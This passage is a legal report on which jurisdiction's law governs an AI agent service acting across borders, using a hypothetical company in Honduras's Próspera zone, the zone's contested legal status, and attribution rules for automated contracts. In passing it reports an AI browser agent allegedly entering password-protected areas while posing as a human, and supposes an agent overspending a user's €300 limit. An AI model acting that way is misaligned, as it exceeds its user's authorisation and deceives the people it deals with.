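# Which country's law governs an AI agent service that acts for users across borders

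## The problem and the three kinds of jurisdiction

An agent service is a company whose AI software acts on a user's instructions. The software places phone calls, sends emails, fills in forms and buys things, and it handles personal data along the way. The company, its users and the people its software deals with are often in different countries, each with its own law on contracts, privacy, phone calls and, increasingly, AI. Lawyers treat the choice among those laws as a matter of jurisdiction and of private international law, the rules for disputes that cross borders. Those rules are much older than AI, and courts worked out many of them for cross-border frauds and cartels, and later for websites.

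### What an agent service does

The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, defines AI agents in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) as increasingly autonomous services that can directly affect real-world environments. Searching the web is not enough to qualify, since many assistants can do that. An agent uses what it finds to plan and act repeatedly, which may include paying for something on the user's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, set a stricter test. Among other things, an agent had to manage at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer, so that it could change things. The legal problem starts with write access, because software that can send messages, make calls and buy things deals with people who never signed up for it, while a chatbot that only answers questions deals only with its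 user.

Ordinary consumers now use such products. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates, and asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. Since November 2026, Muse has also been able to phone businesses for paying subscribers, to make a reservation or wait on hold (Bell, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, 2026). In *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks and save money* (2026), CBS News interviewed a San Francisco woman whose agent got her $250 back by returning her online purchases and also booked an appointment with her electric company.

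A San Franciscan dealing with her own electric company raises few questions about foreign law, but the companies that make AI agents are spread across countries, and so are their suppliers. AI Rudder has its headquarters in Singapore, and its calling tool works inside ChatGPT and Muse, which American companies run, according to the press release *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026), on LiveNews.co.nz. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, American companies made 21, Chinese companies made five, and companies in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands made the other four. Nearly all of the 30 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which are American model families, whatever the seller's nationality. The customers are spread out too. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), providers "overwhelmingly, do not serve a single jurisdiction".

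The person an agent contacts may know none of this. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Someone who does not know that software is contacting them is unlikely to know which country the company behind it is in.

### A running example

A hypothetical company runs an AI agent service and is registered in Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras. This report calls it "the zone company". A special economic zone has its own rules, which replace some of the state's ordinary laws. Próspera's standing under Honduran law is disputed. The zone company has no staff or assets outside Próspera, and it rents its AI model and servers from firms in the United States. The example follows two of its customers.

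Ana is a consumer in Madrid. She does three things:

1. She subscribes to the service.
2. She has her agent buy a bicycle from a shop in Manchester.
3. She has it ring the mobile phone of a stranger in Chicago, who has not agreed to the call. The agent speaks in a synthetic voice and records the conversation.

Ben runs a firm in Toronto, and he uses the service for business:

4. He has his agent email advertisements to 200 people in Sydney.
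5. He has it collect the public profiles of people in Lyon and rank them as candidates for a job.

The five acts involve seven countries, counting Honduras and the country where the rented servers are. A person with a laptop and a telephone could have done each act by hand, and in most cases the law that applies was written with that person in mind. The service adds more parties. Ana's phone call now also involves a company in one country and suppliers in another, and a rule of attribution (the legal rule that decides whose act an automated action counts as) determines whether Ana or the zone company made the call.

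### Prescribing, adjudicating, enforcing

International lawyers split the question of whether American law applies to the zone company into three, because a state has three kinds of power over people and events abroad, each with different limits.

The standard American account of jurisdiction is the Restatement of foreign relations law, a treatise that states the law in numbered rules. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) gives its definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to subject persons or things to legal process, mainly through its courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to use its power to compel obedience, for example by seizing money, shutting down equipment or arresting someone.

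Act 3, the call to Chicago, shows how the three come apart.

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* is an example of prescribing. It bans calls to mobile phones that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the prior express consent of the person called, with exceptions such as emergencies. The ban covers anyone inside the United States and "any person outside the United States if the recipient is within the United States". This is an extraterritorial provision, a rule that applies to people or conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. Under this wording, it doesn't matter that Ana is in Madrid and the zone company is in Honduras. Where state law allows the suit, the stranger can claim actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court may triple the award if the caller acted willfully or knowingly.

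Next, the stranger needs a court with power over the defendant. An American court can hear a claim against an absent foreign company only if the company has "minimum contacts" with the place, a test the Supreme Court laid down in 1945. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out in a guide to internet law that a company can be bound by a Californian privacy law and still be out of reach of California's courts unless it has targeted consumers there. Targeting means directing an offer or activity at people in a particular place, so a passive website that Californians can open does not count. Suppose a Chicago court decides that calling a Chicago number is enough contact and orders the zone company to pay $1,500.

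The company does not pay, and it has no bank account in Illinois for a sheriff to freeze and no employee there to summon. American officials could not collect in Honduras either. According to the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on international law, the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even where its law covered the case and its court had power over the parties. Its officers also may not investigate or make arrests in another country without that country's consent. The United States has jurisdiction to prescribe for this call and, on our supposition, to adjudicate it, but it has no jurisdiction to enforce where the company is.

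Conversely, the same chapter notes that the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against assets on American soil even if American courts could never have heard the original case and American law did not apply to it. This matters for the zone company because, although it has no assets in the United States, it depends on American firms for its model and servers, and American courts can readily reach those firms.

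As early as 1911, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, in a passage that the American Society of International Law quotes, that a state may punish a person for acts done elsewhere that were meant to cause harm within it and did, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". That last condition is hard to meet when the company is offshore.

The sources differ, though less than it first appears, on how freely states may prescribe rules for people abroad. Baker McKenzie says that countries have accepted no meaningful geographical limit on the laws they may write, and that requiring foreign conduct to have a "substantial effect" at home before a state regulates it excludes little in practice. The current Restatement, from 2018, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, but Ryngaert complains that its drafters left the term largely undefined. He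 asks whether a dollar payment between two foreigners connects the deal closely enough to the United States if it passes through an American bank only for clearing, and he suspects that some territorial links are too weak.

The previous edition, from 1987, treated reasonableness as a requirement of international law, so a state with a valid connection still had to hold back if applying its law would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 drafters found too little support for this in state practice, and kept reasonableness only as a way for American courts to interpret American statutes. Ryngaert agrees with them about state practice, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality can still impose some of the same limits. Even on his view, international law gives a company little protection against regulation by foreign legislatures. The company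 is far better protected if nobody can collect a fine or judgment from it.

### Connecting factors

Each law that applies across borders has to name some fact that ties a matter to the country. Lawyers call this the connecting factor. For an agent service, six come up again and again:

- **Registration**: the country or zone under whose law the company exists.
- **Establishment**: the places where the company has an office, staff or some other lasting presence. The two can diverge. The United States treats a company as its own national sometimes because it incorporated there, sometimes because its principal place of business is there, and sometimes on both grounds, as the American Society of International Law notes.
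- **The user's home**: where the customer lives, which matters most when the customer is a consumer.
- **The recipient's location**: where the person who gets the call or message is. The American rule on artificial voices uses this one.
- **The place of effect**: where the consequences fall. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* accepts this for conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect inside the country.
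- **The location of servers**: where the machines that store the data or run the software stand. This is the easiest factor for a company to change, and a link of this sort invites the same doubt that Ryngaert raises about dollar clearing.

Legislatures use different connecting factors in different laws. Baker McKenzie gives three examples from California. The state's ban on secretly tracking people with radio tags binds only a person or entity "in this state". Its wiretapping law covers communications that someone sends from California, receives there, or passes over a line there, wherever the eavesdropper is. Its online privacy act requires a privacy policy of any commercial website, anywhere in the world, that collects personal information about consumers living in California. To find out whether a law reaches a company, one has to read the particular statute, because a general sense of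 where the company is located is not enough.

### A separate answer for each act and each body of law

The question "which jurisdiction governs the zone company?" therefore has no single answer, because it makes sense only for one act and one body of law at a time.

Act 3 is one phone call of perhaps two minutes, but several bodies of law could apply to it. The rules on automated calls depend on where the person called was. A state's rules on recording may depend on a different factor, as California's do. The recording is also personal data about the stranger, so privacy law is relevant, with its own tests for who is covered. If the agent mishandled the call and Ana wants her subscription money back, that is a contract matter between her and the zone company. A regulator of AI systems might also have an interest. The DRCF makes the same point about a shopping assistant, where a single deployment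 could raise issues under data protection, network security, financial, online safety, competition and consumer law. Its four member regulators also agree that agents do not fall outside the regimes they already run.

Contract law works differently from the rest of that list. When a contract crosses borders, a court first asks whether it may hear the case, and then which country's law to use. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls the distinction between these two questions foundational. Because they are separate, a court in one country may decide a dispute under the contract law of another. The law it uses is called the applicable law, and the aim is normally to find one for each issue. Regulatory law has no step for choosing one applicable law. Each state's statute defines its own reach, and two or three of them can cover the same email.

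Rules can also vary within a country. An agent that helped its user with a legal problem would face rules on who may practise law that differ across 51 American jurisdictions, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) concludes that AI systems will have to work out which jurisdiction's rules apply to each decision or action and follow them, perhaps by consulting a regularly updated database of local law. For the zone company, that would mean checking one set of rules before the Chicago call and another before the Sydney emails.

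A simpler method is to write into the terms of service that the law of Próspera governs everything. Baker McKenzie reports that courts in most countries accept such clauses, but not as a way around mandatory rules, which parties cannot escape by choosing another law. Consumer protection and privacy laws are typical examples. The clause also works only between the zone company and the people who accepted it, Ana and Ben. The stranger in Chicago, the 200 people in Sydney and the job candidates in Lyon accepted no terms.

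## What registration in a special economic zone decides

Registration in Próspera determines whether the zone company exists, who controls it, who is liable for its debts, what tax it pays at home and which local permits it needs, separately from any clause in its terms of service. Registration has almost no effect on what the company owes the stranger in Chicago.

### What the place of registration settles

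A company exists because some legal system treats an entry in a registry as a person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Courts elsewhere usually accept that status. The law of the place of incorporation also governs relations between a company, its directors and its shareholders, a rule American lawyers call the internal affairs doctrine. If the zone company's two founders disagree about who may appoint a director, a court in New York would apply Próspera's company rules, even if both founders live in New York. The rule is practical because a company with shareholders in ten countries needs a single set of rules for deciding who sits on its board.

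The same law usually governs limited liability. Suppose the zone company owes Ana €500 and has €50 in the bank. Most courts would apply Próspera's law to decide whether she can collect the rest from the shareholders.

Some countries look beyond where a company is registered. Germany has long applied the law of the place where a company has its actual head office, at least to companies from outside the EU that no treaty protects. In 2008 its Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts. The zone company is registered in Próspera and has all its staff there, so it passes either test. A company whose founder registers it there online and runs it from a flat in Berlin might fail the head-office test. Próspera invites that arrangement by accepting people and companies as electronic residents as well as physical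 ones, according to its official site.

Registration also determines the company's home taxes. The zone's main taxes are a 10% income tax, a 1% tax on land value and a 5% value-added tax on retail sales. Other countries still charge their own taxes. Spain, for example, charges VAT on digital services that companies outside the EU sell to consumers there, so Ana's subscription is taxable in Spain.

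In Próspera, insurers do much of what a regulator does elsewhere. A lawsuit against the zone's promoter (Minicircle, 2026) quotes the zone's own explanation that its regulators are generally "insurance providers, not bureaucratic agencies". A firm in a regulated industry must buy insurance, and the insurer may inspect the firm. A firm can also propose its own rulebook. According to a promotional case study quoted in the same lawsuit, the founder of Seshat, a bank, wrote a custom regulatory framework, and the bank went from raising capital to opening in less than five months. A permit of this kind allows a firm to do business in the zone, but it doesn't allow a bank to take deposits in Madrid.

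The law that governs each of the five acts in the running example does not depend on these matters. Even if Próspera repealed all its telephone rules, the American ban on artificial voices would still cover the call to Chicago.

### Where a zone gets its powers

A special economic zone gets its powers from its host state, which can usually take them back and can't pass on powers it lacks. Honduras, for example, has no authority to exempt anyone from American telephone law, so a zone inside Honduras doesn't either. Within those limits, hosts differ a great deal in how much power they give their zones.

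The Cayman Islands give their special economic zones little legal independence. Under the *Special Economic Zones Act (2023 Revision)* (2023), the Cabinet declares an area to be a zone and appoints most of the Authority that supervises it, including the chair. A business there needs a trade certificate, which the Authority can suspend or revoke if the holder breaks the zone Act, the money-laundering regulations or "any other law in force in the Islands". The Authority must also help to investigate offences that a zone business or its directors may have committed under the Islands' laws. Anyone who knowingly gives the Authority false information on a material point risks five years in prison. An agent service that moved to a zone would get a package of benefits, but ordinary Cayman law would still apply to it.

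The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone, has far more autonomy. A 2004 federal law of the United Arab Emirates exempts such zones from federal civil and commercial law, so the DIFC has its own contract, company and employment law, and its own English-language courts that follow common-law methods. Federal criminal law and federal rules against money laundering still apply there, so the ordinary police and criminal courts deal with a fraud committed in a DIFC office.

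Since 2023, the DIFC has also had a rule that bears directly on agent services. Regulation 10 of its data protection regulations covers systems that process personal data autonomously or semi-autonomously, including for purposes the system itself defines. Whoever deploys such a system must give people clear notice when they first use it, and the system must meet design principles such as fairness and accountability. High-risk uses also require certification and a responsible officer, among other things. The DIFC's data protection law applies to companies incorporated there wherever they process the data. If the zone company moved to the DIFC, it would owe these duties when Ben's agent collected profiles in Lyon, on top of whatever French law required. So registration can add duties towards people abroad, although it can't remove the ones that foreign law imposes.

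Próspera, in Honduras, is a ZEDE, the Spanish acronym for a zone for employment and economic development. A constitutional reform let ZEDEs have their own rules on business, tax and labour, and a special court circuit that the Supreme Court would set up. Honduran law still governed sovereignty, defence, foreign relations, elections, identity documents and crime. Próspera ZEDE describes its residents as "subject to Honduran sovereignty".

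Unusually, the private company that set up the zone, called the "Promoter & Organizer", holds four of the seven seats on the council that makes the zone's rules. The landowners have two seats, and the state appointed the remaining member. According to Minicircle, the company is Honduras Próspera Inc., which is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in Washington.

The zone's site gives two accounts of the council's authority. In one, the Honduran Constitution and a Honduran statute created the zone. In the other, residents delegated "sovereign power" to the council by signing agreements of coexistence. The second account is much weaker, because people can't use a contract to create a government that binds outsiders, and it matters only if the first fails.

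### A company for an AI agent

Próspera now advertises to AI agents as well as to people. Its undated web page *A jurisdiction for AI agents* describes a path for agents to acquire "legal personality — not personhood". Lawyers normally use "legal personality" for the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, as companies do. Próspera uses the term more narrowly. Under its approach, the agent gets no rights as a person and acts through companies formed in the zone.

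Company formation is the only function open to AI agents so far. An agent can form a Próspera company from start to finish through the public API, an interface that lets programs use a service directly. The zone checks the application as it would a human's, covering identity, sanctions lists, beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns the company) and an audit trail. Developers can install a command-line tool, or connect the registry to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can then look up companies and draft applications. Próspera has promised more functions but given no timetable.

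A program files the paperwork, but the result is an ordinary company. The offer includes no special rule on who pays if the company causes harm. If Ana's agent formed a Próspera company and placed the Chicago call in its name, the stranger would have one more possible defendant, probably with no money, and the American rule on artificial voices would still apply. The company's existence doesn't determine whether the call counts as Ana's act, which is a question of attribution.

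Delaware, where a large share of American companies incorporate, has proposed a more elaborate arrangement. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in which an AI agent manages daily affairs. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the framework, so neither is a neutral observer.

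An AIC could own property, take on obligations, and sue and be sued in its own name. It would have one member, a person or an entity, who would have to keep it adequately capitalized. The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the member failed to provide that capital or used the AIC for fraud or wilful violations of law. The AIC would have to log its activities. It would also have to disclose to anyone it deals with that it is taking part in a state test, that Delaware is not vouching for it, the date on which the test is due to end and where to send complaints.

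AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with its own rules. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide which applicants to admit. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. AICs could not engage in banking, and the programme would end after 30 months.

Both schemes give an agent a company to act through. The main difference is that Delaware would require a responsible member and capital from the start, and would make the AIC identify itself to strangers. The identification duty would be a change, since most agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had no documented practice of identifying themselves.

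Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a legal home in the United States, autonomous commerce will move offshore, "beyond the reach of any court". That seems overstated for an agent service, which needs customers, phone lines and a model supplier, most of them onshore. They also write that consumer-protection and criminal law would apply fully to AICs. Even Delaware is therefore not offering to release agents from the duties they owe to others.

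### A zone that lost its legal basis

So far the zone company's registration has been assumed to be valid. In Próspera's case it may not be.

In 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the Constitution to allow "charter cities", an idea promoted by the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012. That December Congress removed the four judges of the constitutional chamber who had ruled against it. In January 2013 Congress passed a new constitutional reform, and eight months later an Organic Law that created the ZEDEs. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, and the court papers of Minicircle, a company that did business in one of them, give the same account of what Congress did after the ruling. Honduras Próspera set up its zone on the island of Roatán under an agreement with the government in 2017.

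In April 2022 a new Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law, but the articles permitting such zones remained in the Constitution. The promoter argued that the repeal was ineffective and that a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic protected American investors in the zone. In December 2022 Honduras Próspera and two other companies brought a $10.7 billion claim under that agreement at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for arbitration between investors and states.

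On 20 September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court held that the zones' legal framework was unconstitutional *ex tunc* (from the start) and that Congress had validly repealed the law in 2022. The first holding is worse for a zone company, because it means the company was never entered in a lawful registry. If the court had struck the framework down only for the future, as courts can, a company registered in 2021 would have been lawfully formed, and the dispute would be about winding it up or moving it.

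Under the trade agreement, the arbitration tribunal may award damages or the return of property, but it can't reinstate a statute or overturn a Honduran judgment. Even if Honduras Próspera won the full $10.7 billion it claims, the award would not change the legal status of the companies on its registry.

Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but the case went on. ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026) reported the country's formal return in July, and membership took effect on 16 August, according to Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026). In El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026), the head of the central bank described the return as a way "to have clear rules". The return was a gesture towards foreign investors in general and did not change the zones' status.

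Próspera has kept operating. In June, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it as consolidating its hold on land in Roatán despite the rulings. The dispute with the state sharpened in September, when the zone appointed its own "civil prosecutor". Lopez's *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (2026) reported that Honduras's state attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, said the appointment had no place in Honduran law. His office at first considered talks. Days later it turned to criminal law, a power that host states almost always keep, and filed a complaint against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero's *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (2026).

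Próspera responded by asking for talks that would include the state attorney's office, El Heraldo reported on 22 September in *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Honduras's anti-corruption council had called for talks a few days earlier, and its director regarded the Supreme Court's ruling as a starting point that left matters unresolved (Ortega, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*). *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026), an investors' guide published that same week, described the zones as "legally void". Próspera's own site still presents the Constitution and the ZEDE law as the zone's foundation.

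### Minicircle v. Honduras Próspera

Minicircle, a gene-therapy company from Texas, sued Honduras Próspera in Delaware on 25 August 2026, in a case that tests what the 2024 ruling means for people who did business in the zone. Everything in this account of the dispute is an allegation on which no court has yet ruled.

Minicircle became an electronic resident in 2021, through a Próspera subsidiary, so it could run clinical trials there. It alleges that the promoter's executives repeatedly assured its chief executive that the zone enforced its banking rules strictly. It also alleges that one of them recommended Seshat Bank, the bank with the custom rulebook. Minicircle opened an account there in August 2023.

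In 2024 the bank announced it would wind down. The zone's officials allegedly told Minicircle not to worry because "the money is there". A wire transfer that September never arrived. The bank's founder then proposed to pay in bitcoin through a trading firm. Minicircle filled in the firm's identity forms on websites that turned out to be counterfeit. The zone's financial regulator ordered the bank to pay and, when it did not, put it into forced liquidation in January 2025.

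Minicircle says the regulator revealed only afterwards that it had waived the $10 million capital requirement for this bank, and that Minicircle accounted for about 99% of the bank's incoming transactions. The insurance meant to replace heavier regulation would pay at most about $55,000. Minicircle seeks at least $1.8 million, plus punitive damages, for fraud and for promises it relied on.

Minicircle uses the 2024 ruling to argue that Honduras Próspera, the zone's promoter, is answerable for the conduct of the zone's regulator. The regulator was a department of a company that existed only under Próspera's law. Minicircle argues that, because the ruling was retroactive, neither the zone nor that company ever legally existed, so Honduras Próspera was "the actual actor" throughout. The fraud claim could stand without this argument, since Honduras Próspera's executives allegedly made many of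 the assurances themselves.

No reply from Honduras Próspera has turned up in the press. The position it took with its residents after the repeal suggests it would reply that the zone was lawful and that its regulator was a separate body responsible for its own decisions. That reply would also fit its arbitration claim, which depends on having lost a valid zone.

Minicircle's argument also creates a problem for Minicircle, because its own subsidiary and the bank were both Próspera companies. If the registry was void, neither company existed, and it becomes harder to say who held the account and with whom.

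### Who answers for a company that may not exist

The zone company would face the same problem if Ana or the stranger in Chicago sued it. A foreign court would normally apply the law of the place of registration to decide whether the company exists. That law is now Honduran law as the Supreme Court has stated it, and on a plain reading the company does not exist under it.

US Supreme Court precedents differ on whether acts done under an unconstitutional statute can still have legal effect. *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) held that a county board created by an unconstitutional Tennessee statute had never legally existed and that the bonds it issued were void. In *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940), the court reasoned that people rely on a statute before it is struck down, and that their reliance can have consequences that a later ruling doesn't erase. Neither case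 binds a court dealing with a Honduran zone, but they show the choice it would face. A company that registered in 2021, when the law was in force, has a good reliance argument, but one that registered after September 2024 has a poor one because it could have looked up the ruling.

American courts also sometimes stop a person who dealt with a business as a company from later denying that it was one. This doctrine might hold Ana to her contract, because she accepted the zone company's terms. It does not apply to the stranger in Chicago, who never agreed to deal with a company.

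If the company does not exist, liability moves to the people behind it. The model statute that many American states follow makes people personally liable if they act for a company they know was never incorporated, and a court could treat the owners of an unincorporated business as partners. The founders would then lose protection of their own savings, which was their main reason for registering. The agreements of coexistence might survive as private contracts among the residents who signed them, but they would not restore that protection, because a contract between residents can't limit what a stranger may claim.

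In principle, a void registry widens the set of people who can be sued, but they may be hard to find. Minicircle alleges that the bank's founder stopped answering in early 2025, that the zone's regulator could not locate him either, and that Delaware had already voided the bank's American affiliate for unpaid taxes. Minicircle sued the promoter, which was still a Delaware corporation.

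## Whose act it is when an agent acts

To decide which country's law applies to an act, one usually has to know first whose act it was, because many connecting factors are facts about a person, such as a consumer's home or a company's seat. In act 2, Ana's agent orders a bicycle from a shop in Manchester, and its clicks on the shop's website are the same whether the buyer is Ana or the zone company. If Ana is the buyer, she is a consumer living in Madrid, and consumers in Britain and the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. If the zone company is the buyer and Ana only receives the goods, the buyer is a business in Próspera and has no such right.

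An American rule on electronic messages depends on attribution in the same way. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model statute for the American states. Under section 15, a message counts as sent from the sender's place of business, or from the sender's home if the sender has no place of business, unless the parties agree otherwise. The location of the computer is irrelevant. The drafters were considering conflict-of-laws questions, and reasoned that people often don't know where the systems that carry their messages are. Under this rule, the bicycle order counts as sent from Madrid if Ana sent it and from Próspera if the zone company did. It does not count as sent from the United States in either case, even though the model and the servers are there.

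### Legal agents and AI agents

In law, an agent is a person, such as a company's purchasing manager, with authority to act for and bind someone else, called the principal. A Baker McKenzie client alert on AI agents describes two kinds of authority. Actual authority exists when the principal has expressly or impliedly authorized the agent to act. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorized. If a human agent exceeds both, the outsider can usually sue the agent personally.

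An AI agent is software. It has no money, cannot be a defendant and, under ordinary law, cannot hold authority. The 1999 Act's term "electronic agent" is confusing, because its drafters meant a tool and reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, likewise calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality" in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting. It kept the word "decision" out of one article so that nobody would infer that a system has a will. The DRCF describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an agent acting on behalf of users, which is a fair description of the products but doesn't give the software legal authority.

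The law of agency can still matter, because the zone company is a legal person (if its registration is valid) and it has promised to do things for Ana. A court might therefore treat the company itself as her agent. The rules on contracts determine which country's agency law would decide whether it is.

### The user, the company and the model supplier

The bicycle order could be the act of any of three parties. Ana asked for a bicycle, supplied the card and will ride it. The zone company built the service, connected the model to a browser and a payment system, and runs it. The American model supplier trained the model that picked this bicycle, but it sells the same model to many businesses and knows nothing about Ana's instructions.

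Both the company's settings and Ana's use of them affect whose act it is. Some agents pause for approval before each action, and others carry out whole workflows unsupervised. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* treats this as a design choice that the developer, the deployer or the end user may make. If the zone company shipped its agent with approvals switched off, Ana looks less responsible for an unexpected action than if she had switched them off herself.

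More than one answer may also be right, because different bodies of law attribute acts for different purposes. Contract law identifies the parties to an agreement, and negligence law identifies who was careless. Telephone rules depend on who "made" a call. Privacy law separates the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Act 3 could be Ana's under one of these and the zone company's under another.

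An American court has rejected, at an early stage of a case, the argument that an AI agent necessarily inherits its user's authorization. Baker McKenzie describes the case, in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent. The agent had allegedly entered password-protected areas through customers' accounts and passed itself off as a person browsing. The court issued a preliminary injunction, but it is on hold during an appeal, so the question remains open. If the ruling stands, the developer could be liable for unlawful access even though a customer asked for every step.

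### Rules for automated contracts

Contract law has the most developed rules on attribution, because companies let computers place orders decades before people called software an agent. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every American state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program used independently to initiate an action or respond to one, in whole or in part, without review by an individual.

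Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a human being can also form one. A contract needs intention, which software lacks, but the drafters reasoned that the intention comes from programming and using the machine.

Section 9, not section 14, determines whose contract it is. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and the drafters' comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. In one of the drafters' examples, a computer is programmed to reorder goods when stock runs low. The purchase order is the act of the computer's owner, just as if an employee had typed it. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the order to the machine, "as opposed to the person operating or programing the machine".

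That phrase worked well in 1999, when the same business typically operated the machine and set its instructions. In the running example, the zone company does the programming, while Ana types a sentence into an app. It is unclear whether she "operates" the agent, and the comment gives no guidance on choosing between her and the company. The 2000 federal statute on electronic signatures has a similar gap. It protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which, as Baker McKenzie notes, leaves courts room to decide when it is.

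The drafters wrote that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition of electronic agent accordingly.

Article 12 of the 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts is narrower than the American Act. It prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did, whether the system dealt with a person or with another system, but it has no express rule on attribution. The convention was in force in 18 states when UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law. It excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it would not cover Ana's bicycle, though it could cover a purchase by Ben's firm.

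In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted by consensus the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a state enacts it. It repeats the protection in article 12 and extends it to acts in the performance of a contract, such as an automated rejection of an insurance claim. Earlier UNCITRAL texts assumed that a contracting party, or someone on its behalf, programmed or operated the system. The Model Law reflects a market in which parties may also use systems run by a third party over which they have little control, as Ana does.

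Article 7 contains the attribution rules:

1. Between the parties to a contract, any attribution procedure they have agreed on applies. It may be in the rules of a platform that both have accepted.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person "who uses the system for that purpose".
3. A court may not refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. The legal consequences of attribution are left to other law.

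The second rule is meant to find the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Courts may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the purpose of the contract and the customs of the trade. The user does not need to know what the system did at each step. UNCITRAL's guide adds that the test is not who operates the system. This suggests that the action is Ana's, although she could use the control factor to argue otherwise.

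Article 8, on unexpected actions, is optional for states and applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the first did not expect it. Several states involved in the drafting thought even this rule unnecessary, since existing law on mistake already covers many of the same cases.

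### A limit of €300 and a payment of €900

Suppose Ana tells her agent to spend no more than €300 on the bicycle, and it pays the Manchester shop €900. Assume for now that the law governing the sale includes the Model Law with article 8.

The sale is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Under article 7 the purchase is very probably Ana's, even though the price surprised her, because she used the system to buy a bicycle. She then has to rely on article 8, and she meets its first condition fairly easily if the zone company presented the limit as firm. If the company's terms warned that the agent might exceed the limit, the shop could argue that she should have expected it, though according to the guide a user may not readily understand such technical information.

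She will probably lose on the second condition. The shop listed a bicycle at €900 and received an order for it at €900, so it had no reason to suspect anything. If the agent had written to the shop beforehand that its user's budget was €300, or if the order had carried the limit in a form the shop's system could read, then the shop should have known about the limit and could not hold her to the purchase.

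Ana might have been better off with a human assistant. Under the same private limit, he would have had no actual authority to pay €900, so the shop would have needed apparent authority, based on something Ana herself had said or done. The assistant's own assurance would not be enough. If software is treated as a tool, the order is simply Ana's, and the shop doesn't have to prove that anyone had authority. Handing over a saved card may well amount to apparent authority, so the result will often be the same in both cases, but it need not be.

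Section 10 of the American Act also lets an individual withdraw if she makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must give prompt notice, return what she received and not have benefited from it. So if Ana had mistyped the order herself on a site with no confirmation page, she could withdraw on those terms. Errors by her own software fall under the general law of mistake instead, where it again matters what the shop had reason to know.

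Ana's practical remedy is to return the bicycle within 14 days, which she can do because the agent's act was attributed to her, making her the buyer. If she misses the deadline, she has a claim against the zone company for breaking its promise to respect the limit. The Model Law does not affect such claims. The extra payment was €600, but a court might award her less if she keeps a bicycle worth €900.

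### The plea that the AI acted alone

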